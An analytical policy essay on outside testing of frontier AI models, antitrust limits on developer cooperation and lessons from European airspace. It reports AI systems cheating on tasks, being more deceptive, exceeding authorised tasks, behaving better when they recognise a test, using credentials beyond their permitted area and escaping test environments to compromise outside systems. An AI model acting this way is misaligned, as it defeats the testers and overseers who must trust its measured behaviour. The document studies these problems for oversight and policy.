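The British institute has gone further than a competitor probably could. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The institute had switched off the safeguards on two OpenAI models and tested them on a simulated company network. Both broke in without help in every completed run. The test somewhat overstated what the models can do, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But the institute said the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the two models' cyber abilities.

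OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the public read the result only after the model was on sale. The institute may have told OpenAI the result earlier, and it has tested at least one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, before release. Even so, a developer that receives a worrying result can fix the problem, delay the model or release it anyway.

CAISI depends less on permission when a developer publishes a model's weights. For its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), it downloaded the Chinese company's models and ran them on its own servers. In the international network's first joint trial, American, British and Singaporean testers all examined Meta's Llama 3.1, which is also downloadable, to see whether different institutes would get similar results. Testing downloadable models is useful for developing common methods, but the most powerful models are closed, and their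 owners control access.

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outsider can learn a lot with better access, though little of it may reach the public. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research.

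Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since the evidence that best explains rapid progress may also be the most useful to a competitor. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about material they cannot see. METR did show some independence by saying publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The French and Hungarian supervisory authorities could not easily have criticised the providers they oversaw in this way, because they depended on them so heavily.

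Gray Swan needs less cooperation and can compare more companies. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) records how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 per cent. Google's two models differ much more than the three companies' best models do, so a developer's reputation is a poor substitute for testing each model. However, Gray Swan cannot use this kind of test to warn the public about unreleased models.

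Developers also differ in how much outside testing they invite. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a wide range of external testers. The index gave overall failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Under a voluntary system, the most cooperative companies may receive the closest examination.

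### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's finding that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

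OpenAI gave up a planned release while its rivals were launching theirs, which is good evidence that internal testing can stop a release even at a commercially awkward time. The decision may also have made business sense, because an agent that exceeded its instructions might have been hard to sell. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases more generally.

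OpenAI controlled the decision at every stage. It wrote the standard, ran the tests reported in the press and judged the result. It could have lowered the standard or accepted the risk. No outside tester could overrule it, and another developer with the same results might have released the model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, within two months, after again deciding for itself that the model was ready.

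An AI tester can report that a model is deceptive but cannot keep it off the market, much as the Network Manager can report a shortage of capacity but cannot end it. The two cases are alike only in who has the authority to act. OpenAI used its authority to be stricter than any outsider required, whereas the authority that European states kept mostly protected existing arrangements.

### When a model recognises a test

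Even with better access, test results will be too favourable if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test.

The UK AI Security Institute measured this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. We can see why this matters with a simple formula:

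*measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b*

Here *s* is the share of test runs in which the model considers that it may be in a test, *a* is how often it misbehaves in those runs, and *b* is how often it misbehaves in the others. Suppose *a* is zero and *b* is 10 per cent. If *s* is 96 per cent, testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.4 per cent. If the model rarely suspected a test in ordinary use, the real rate would be close to 10 per cent, about 25 times the measured rate.

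These rates of misbehaviour are invented, and the real ones could be much less alarming. A model can mention that it might be in a test and still act as it otherwise would have. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that in one set of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its permitted area in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, down from 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. The newer model may be safer, better at recognising tests, or both. Anthropic said that the model's frequent suspicion that it was being tested made its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

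Researchers who can see inside a model can weaken the internal signals associated with recognising a test and check whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to the system card, the safety report published with the model. Outsiders who can only send messages to a model cannot do this, so the limited access that was enough for the 2025 joint exercise would be inadequate for some of the most important tests today.

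Sharing tests can make them less reliable. If every developer uses the same scenarios, descriptions of them may end up in training data, and future models may recognise them. Developers may also train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on the tests that count. A joint body could keep some tests secret, but its members would then have to let an independent team write them. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this difficulty in 2025 because each used tests the other had not designed.

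Rare behaviour is hard to detect even if a model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's scheming tests ran each scenario 100 times. A model that schemes in 1 per cent of runs has about a 37 per cent chance of never scheming in 100 runs (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). That risk of missing the behaviour may be acceptable in research, but a widely used model could face a comparable situation many thousands of times a day. More runs would help, and one of the better arguments for common methods is that they would let testers pool their results.

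Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after testers accidentally connected them to the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A joint laboratory would have to be at least as secure as the developers' own.

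### What the law requires

The EU has the strictest testing rules of the three jurisdictions whose incident-reporting laws we compared earlier. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and document the results. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model as a hostile user might.

Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice must also have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They must give these evaluators adequate access, which can include access to a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with all of this could investigate whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

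The code exempts a company from using outside evaluators if its model is comparable to one already proven safe, or if the company cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Both exceptions are sensible in principle, since minor updates do not need a full examination and qualified testers are scarce. But "reasonable efforts" leaves room for argument, as "optimum use of airspace" did in the law on functional airspace blocks. Much will depend on how closely the Commission checks companies' claims that they qualify.

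Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act. It can evaluate a model itself, demand access to it and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Voluntary testers have no such binding power. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission will usually act only after people have started using it.

California relies mainly on disclosure. Under Senate Bill 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's law is similar. Customers and journalists can pressure a company that avoids outside testing, but neither state requires a good result before release.

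### Amodei's proposal and the objection to it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed a much stricter American law. Companies developing the most advanced models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

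The strongest part of the proposal is that it would also apply to competitors. A developer that waits three months alone gives its rivals three months to catch up, so it has a reason to keep the wait short. If all of them must wait, each loses much less by being careful. SESAR's legal deadlines dealt with a similar problem among national providers. An American law would still leave out developers in China, and Amodei's plan would be harder to sustain if those developers were close behind.

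Evaluators inside the companies could also examine models before release and see evidence that never reaches the public, as METR did. But the government would need enough experts to understand what they found. The Performance Review Board could not verify the Dutch provider's explanation of its costs, even though air traffic control changes slowly and providers have reported similar figures for years. AI evaluators, by contrast, would have to judge new systems within weeks.

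David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to serve their own interests (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Sacks and other critics had made a similar argument in July about scrutiny of models with downloadable weights. They feared that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

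Sacks has a point about costs. A testing programme that costs several million dollars is a minor expense for Anthropic but could be too expensive for a startup. Rules that require a developer to withdraw a faulty model would also put open models at a disadvantage, since nobody can recall downloaded weights. Amodei uses that fact to argue that open models are harder to keep safe.

But the proposal would restrict Anthropic too, and the government could use it to stop the company's training runs. Lawmakers could answer much of the objection by applying the rules only to the most capable models, funding the tests with a levy on the largest developers, and giving smaller companies and open-model developers a say in the standards. These changes would make it harder for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to write the rules for everyone else, though they would not satisfy someone who opposes all government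 control of AI development.

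## How competition law limits cooperation among AI developers

The EU required its member states to form functional airspace blocks, and the Commission took formal action against most of them for cooperating too little. AI developers could instead face legal action for cooperating too much. Rival companies that agree on which models to release and when may break competition law (called antitrust law in the US), even if they want to prevent harm.

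Competition law hardly hindered cooperation in European airspace. Governments signed the agreements, each national provider had a near-monopoly at home, and the Court of Justice had ruled in its SAT judgment that competition rules, which were written for businesses, did not apply to Eurocontrol. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are discussing a joint standards body, but they sell competing products to the same customers and have no such protection.

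### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as "per se" violations, which are illegal whatever their effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which compares an agreement's harm to competition with any benefit to competition. A company that loses a private antitrust lawsuit can owe its customers three times their losses.

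Suppose two rival developers learn that their next models could help a novice make a dangerous virus. They could respond together in several ways:

| Joint act | Risk under US law | Reason, and what would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| One warns the other about a prompt that gets past the safeguards | Low | The warning need not contain commercial information. The risk rises if it reveals prices, costs or launch plans. |
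| They adopt the same test for dangerous biological knowledge | Low to moderate | Courts usually apply the rule of reason to technical standards. The risk rises if the test shuts out smaller rivals. |
| They agree on a score above which neither will release a model | Moderate to high | The agreement limits what each can sell. The risk is lower if the score is only a recommendation. |
| They agree to hold both models back for three months | High | A court could see this as a restriction on output and treat it as illegal per se. |

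American courts have little experience with safety agreements between AI developers, so these ratings are estimates from general principles. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* takes a similar view of the two extremes. It presumes that current law permits some sharing of security information, but warns that a coordinated delay might be a per se violation.

Safety is a weak defence for such a delay. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they said competition was pushing them to release models too early.

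The threshold is the hardest case because it can have the same effect as a delay. If both models score too high, neither company can sell its model until it has improved the safeguards. The companies would face less legal risk if an independent body published the threshold and each company decided for itself whether to follow it, but either company could then ignore the threshold when it mattered most.

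### What legal caution has prevented

Legal caution can affect even the warnings developers exchange about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic found that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a single account might not look suspicious. If developers compared network addresses and typical prompts, they could recognise the same campaign sooner.

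Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified in 2026 that antitrust law had made its members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it at all.

Meserole's account is good evidence that the law has a chilling effect, because he has direct knowledge of what members talk about. But the Forum would benefit from legal protection, and rivalry may explain some of the silence. Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. An exemption would remove the legal obstacle but leave these in place.

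### The July 2026 Act

Two senators and two representatives introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to give developers that protection. Adam Schiff and George Whitesides are Democrats, and Jim Banks and Bob Latta are Republicans. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
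- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
- AI makes it substantially harder for people to monitor, control or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the outcomes above.
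- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that could lead to one of these outcomes or would benefit one of the four countries.

The protection covers two activities. The first is exchanging information about a covered risk, or assistance with it, including software, hardware, data and staff. The second is agreeing to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI to reduce a covered risk. The two developers in the virus example could therefore agree to the three-month delay. A company that receives information must use it only for security and have internal controls to keep it away from, for example, its sales team.

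Companies planning a joint delay must first notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so they could begin the next day. The notice is exempt from freedom of information law. This protects details that an attacker could exploit, but customers might never learn that a delay was coordinated.

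The exemption is a defence, so companies must prove in court that they more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively to address a covered risk. "Exclusively" means that no more than an insubstantial part of the action may serve another purpose. This could be hard to prove for a developer whose model is running late, because a joint delay would also help it catch up. Its lawyers would want records showing why the companies chose a delay of three months rather than six.

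The bill lists conduct that stays illegal, including price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolisation, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. The text applies this list only to the exchange of information and assistance, not to joint delays, although the sponsors' summary does not mention that limit. Companies could not easily exploit the gap, since a delay meant to raise prices would fail the test of exclusive purpose. But lawmakers could remove the doubt by applying the list to joint delays too.

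**Injunctions and private lawsuits.** The Attorney General can ask a court to stop companies that fail to prove their defence. The court can also stop a sincere agreement if the Attorney General shows that it is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. Those risks might increase if a delay let a less careful developer take the lead. Customers keep the right to sue over anything the exemption does not cover.

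### Latta's June amendment and the position in Congress

Latta had offered an earlier version as an amendment to a larger House bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June, uses much of the same wording but gives companies less protection and enforcement agencies more power.

| | June amendment | July Act |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for joint delays | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Coordinating a delay or making an agreement to delay |
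| Who receives notice | The Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |
| How companies lose protection | Either agency determines that they acted in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive | They fail to prove their defence in court, or the Attorney General shows that their actions would probably increase risk |
| Self-improving AI | A "reasonable" risk of serious harm | A "substantial" risk of serious harm |
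| Critical infrastructure | Includes effects on national economic security | Omits economic security |

The most important change is in how companies lose protection. Under the June text, a company acting in good faith could lose the exemption because an agency disagreed with it about what was reasonable, so few lawyers would advise a client to rely on the exemption. The July text requires the government to make its case to a judge, which gives companies more certainty but makes it harder to stop abuse quickly.

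Congress has not passed the Act. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so supporters could still seek an exemption in the final text.

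### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all such subscribers across the country. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make a subscription worth less.

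The complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Its case is that the companies made their agreement "in public", as Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains. It relies on this sequence:

1. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to coordinate a slowdown. The complaint treats this as an offer.
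2. The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposal. The complaint treats such responses as acceptance.
3. On 14 September Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day the company confirmed that it was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which the complaint treats as confirmation.

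The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. The first inference is weak, since a careful company might ask about the law in order to stay within it. If courts accepted the inference, executives would have a reason to stop asking.

The plaintiffs will probably find it hard to prove a specific agreement. American courts do not infer one merely because rivals behave alike, and public support for an idea is not a promise to hold back a product. Anthropic and OpenAI also each released leading models in November. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra ten days after the lawsuit began, but a company can lawfully make that decision alone.

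The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and it does not have to. Under the engineers' case, a sincere belief that competition is dangerous would not make an agreement to restrict it legal.

### Whether AI developers need a waiver

Amodei wanted the government to mediate safety discussions between the companies or "at least enable" them. To enable them, it would have to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but would not have to take part. A waiver would let the companies discuss slowing down together, so that none lost customers by slowing down alone.

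OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, but Altman said the company did not need an exemption or new legislation to begin work on safety assurance. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, gives this view some support in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

Amodei and Altman may disagree less than it seems. Sharing warnings and developing tests probably do not require a waiver, but agreeing to slow down probably does. Altman's statement did not show that a joint delay would be legal.

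In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers to a question about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. They gave several reasons:

- American antitrust law has long disfavoured exemptions, and a standards organisation might be able to work within the existing rules.
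- Industries have often used safety to justify standards that harmed competitors.
- Agencies can change or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law that technology has made obsolete.
- Competition agencies lack the expertise to decide how much competition to sacrifice for safety.

One expert preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers' incentives do not lead them to prevent serious risks. Another supported an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, fearing a slippery slope without either. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts or say how many it had asked, so the answers are more useful as arguments than as a measure of professional opinion.

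The experts' second reason has a precedent. In the 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit. They won the vote, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A body that certifies AI models could similarly exclude a competitor if its largest members controlled the vote.

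Other critics think the companies are requesting an exemption to protect themselves from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both new regulations and antitrust exemptions (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, but the administration later took a similar position. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they also propose a way to organise safety talks.

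These critics have a stronger case against shared standards than against a joint delay by the leading developers. A startup may be unable to afford to meet shared standards, while a delay gives smaller rivals time to catch up. The July Act would not let companies impose a test on anyone else, and startups could use its protection too. But a dominant group could still agree to limit products that customers want, so the requirements of good faith and exclusive purpose matter.

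### Agency guidance and review letters

Developers can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The FTC can give a similar advisory opinion. Both often take months, according to Just Security. A shortage of experienced staff may lengthen the wait, as Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* suggests.

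A review letter that takes months to arrive is useless for an urgent warning about a jailbreak. The delay matters much less for a permanent standards body, because its founders could submit its rules for review before it opened. For example, the three companies could ask whether they may share test results, and leave launch dates out of the plan.

Another route is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit antitrust damages to actual losses instead of three times that amount. Courts must also judge the venture under the rule of reason. This could suit a joint testing laboratory with a written contract, but not researchers at different companies who need to compare notes the same day.

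General guidance would help with everyday contacts, but there is less of it than there used to be. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have since asked for comments on a replacement. In April 2026 the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, but by August the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security cooperation.

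Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In April 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. Some companies still hesitated, because a statement from federal agencies does not bind private plaintiffs or settle claims under state law. In December 2015 Congress passed a law protecting such sharing. Much of the July Act's structure comes from that law.

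Just Security uses this history to argue that AI developers need legislation as well as guidance. Its writers are not neutral, because they had drafted their own proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the Act's sponsors. But the subscribers' lawsuit supports their point. Four customers brought it without the government's help, so guidance could not have prevented the case, though it might have strengthened the companies' defence.

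The government could also require a delay by law. A company that waits to comply with the law has not made an agreement with its rivals. A 2026 executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before developers release new frontier models. If several developers wanted to offer 90 days but feared falling behind competitors, they would take a legal risk by agreeing on the longer period among themselves. A law requiring 90 days would remove that risk.

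### EU competition law

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. EU competition law applies to foreign companies whose agreements affect the European market, and the Commission can fine them up to 10 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it allows an exception if an agreement meets four conditions:

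1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. The agreement does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Companies normally assess this for themselves and have to prove it if someone challenges them. They can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question, but it does not have to give any.

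The exception can apply even when companies agree to stop selling something. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement among most of Europe's washing-machine makers to phase out their least efficient models. Customers had fewer machines to choose from, but they saved electricity, and society benefited from less pollution. AI developers could argue that withholding a dangerous model benefits the public in a similar way. Their case would be harder to prove, because electricity savings are easier to measure than the benefit of preventing a catastrophe.

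In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal requirement. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. Car makers may work together on technology, but these three had used their cooperation to limit how far they cleaned emissions. A common safety threshold could similarly limit safety improvements if AI developers agreed to treat it as a maximum.

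The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more favourable to common test methods. Under them, a technical standard normally raises no competition concern if anyone affected can take part, the process is transparent, compliance is voluntary and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. A standards body for AI could meet these conditions by opening its membership and leaving release decisions to each developer. If it required members to withhold models that failed a test, it could no longer rely on that guidance and might have to justify the requirement under the four conditions in Article 101.

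## Which conditions carry over from airspace to AI testing

Competition law leaves AI developers room to share tests and warnings, but doesn't give them a reason to. European governments had a legal duty to cooperate and still kept their own control centres, because some of them would have lost more than they gained from a merger. Some of the conditions behind that choice also exist among AI developers, but others are missing, and several favour sharing.

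In the table, a condition "holds" if it affects AI testing as it affected European airspace, "fails" if AI testing lacks it, and "reverses" if the opposite is true of AI testing. The European column comes from the public record, but the verdicts are inferences.

| Condition | European airspace | AI testing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A veto for every party | No merger without the consent of each government involved | A developer can refuse, but the others can continue without it | Holds for restraint on release, fails for shared tests |
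| Losses fall on the party that yields | The provider whose centre closes | The developer whose model fails | Holds |
| Rivalry | Mostly national monopolies | Companies compete for the same customers | Reverses |
| Daily dependence | Every flight across a border needs a handover | A model works without a rival's test | Fails |
| An authority above the parties | EU law, which governments help to write | Strong within one country, absent between the US and China | Reverses at home, fails worldwide |
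| Who pays | Airlines, which do not run the service | Probably the developers under test | Reverses |
| Number of parties | 37 en-route providers in 2014 | Six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and others outside it | Reverses |
| An agreed measure of success | Minutes of delay, cost per service unit | None | Fails |
| Staff attitudes | Controllers' unions opposed mergers | Over 1,100 employees asked for the means to slow down | Reverses |
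| Speed of change | Equipment and laws last for many years | New models appear within months | Reverses |

### Vetoes, losses and rivals

Geography made each national provider hard to replace. If France refused to merge its control centres, most flights between Germany and Spain would still have to cross French airspace. No AI developer is as hard to work around in testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning their standards body without Meta, and they can compare test results whether or not Meta joins. A refusal matters much more when the aim is to keep a dangerous ability off the market, because one developer's release can make it available.

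Losses are distributed in almost the same way in AI testing as in airspace. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the benefits of preparing for AI failures spread across society, while the burden falls on whoever has to slow development, limit a product's use or keep emergency capacity in reserve. European airlines and national providers were in much the same position.

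A small control centre could guess that a merger would close it, but before a round of tests no AI company knows for certain whose model will fail. That uncertainty helps the developers, because a rule is easier to accept before you know whom it will hurt. The advantage shrinks if a company already suspects that its own model is weak.

Competition gives AI developers more to lose by yielding than national air traffic providers had. A provider that fell behind its neighbours kept nearly all its traffic, whereas a developer that delays a model may lose customers permanently. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe how this can become a race to the bottom. One company cuts its safety work to move faster, and its competitors cut theirs to keep up. Their competitive positions end up roughly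 the same as before, but their products are riskier.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely:

- The companies trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates loses little if the others do not.
- A company gains little by cheating.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Sharing tests does well on the third and fourth points, since a developer that contributes a test keeps it even if nobody else contributes. A joint delay does badly on both, because a company that honors the delay loses sales to one that breaks it.

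Other industries also reward speed without such a race. Askell and colleagues think drug companies have avoided one mainly because regulation, liability and market pressure make selling unsafe products expensive. Competition can even improve safety if customers prefer safer models, but most customers would need test results they trust to judge which models are safer.

### Dependence, authority and money

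National providers had to work together every day. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett notes that controllers who handle international flights must speak English as well as the local language so they can talk to foreign pilots. A country that ignored this rule would disrupt its own flights, so the rule needs little enforcement. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, similarly conclude that groups cooperate more easily when each member's interests match the group's.

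AI developers depend on each other much less than air traffic control providers do. Claude works equally well whether or not OpenAI has tested it. A testing agreement therefore has no natural equivalent of the take-off clearance that makes departure slots binding, and someone would have to create one. For example, large customers could refuse to buy a model that has no test report, or cloud companies could refuse to host it.

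Governments have more power over AI developers than the Commission had over governments. France and Germany voted on the laws meant to change their own air traffic control providers, whereas OpenAI and Google can lobby Congress but have no vote there. This advantage doesn't extend to foreign developers, because the US government cannot order a Chinese company to wait. Barrett points out that no world government can enforce international agreements, so an agreement has to give each country its own reason to comply.

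The source of funding also differs. European airlines paid for air traffic control but had little say in how providers organised it. In AI testing, the companies being examined would probably pay the examiner. They can easily afford this, but they may also use the money to influence the result. The same risk arose in France when the supervisory authority shared a budget with the provider it oversaw. A levy fixed several years in advance would reduce this risk, because a developer could not withhold it after a bad report.

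### Numbers, measures and speed

A small group can discipline its members more easily. According to Barrett, a punishment works only if it hurts the cheat enough to deter cheating and the others are better off carrying it out than letting the matter go. Two countries that share a polluted lake can meet both conditions if each cleans up only as long as the other does. In a large group, members that stop cooperating to punish one cheat also harm everyone who behaved well, so the threat is less believable.

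Six developers are closer in number to the two countries on the lake than 37 national providers are. But those six are only the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and a plan to hold back a dangerous ability may also need the cooperation of developers outside it.

The lack of an agreed measure is a more serious obstacle. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players could prevent a disaster if they together contributed enough. When the players did not know how much was enough, they stopped contributing, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. AI developers likewise disagree about how capable a model has to be before it is too dangerous to release.

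A good measure would not be enough, however, because someone still has to give way once it shows who is falling short. Europe could measure delay to a tenth of a minute, and governments still protected their control centres.

Rapid change leaves less time to build trust. Mengesha notes that the organisations responsible for nuclear safety and similar risks learned to work together over decades, often after accidents. Askell and colleagues add that very fast progress could leave AI developers with only one real chance to cooperate. A company that expects no later chance has little reason to fear retaliation if it doesn't cooperate.

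But the speed of AI development also removes the obstacle that long equipment contracts posed to European mergers. A test written this year may be useless next year, so developers have less old investment to protect. They could try an arrangement for six months and then change it.

### The employees' letter

Air traffic controllers and their unions helped make mergers politically impossible. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies took nearly the opposite position in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter had 1,171 signatures at an early count, and Willison reports a later count of 1,324.

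The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

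Senior managers signed too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also said in a statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world might at some point need to pace AI development. The letter is therefore poor evidence that staff would force a reluctant management to act, but better evidence that managers who want to cooperate would face less resistance from their own employees than European ministers did.

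Even that support is untested. Controllers were fighting specific plans that threatened their jobs, whereas signing a letter requires little sacrifice. Employees who own shares might be less supportive of a particular delay if it reduced the value of those shares. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI.

Employees of AI developers may also become easier to replace than air traffic controllers. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, according to Axios. If AI takes over more of the research as well, researchers will have less leverage when they threaten to stop work.

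### Best effort, total effort and weakest effort

How much one refusal matters depends on what the parties are trying to produce. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves just as much for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to safety research. A company bears the full cost of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit, so it tends to do too little and rely on others' work.

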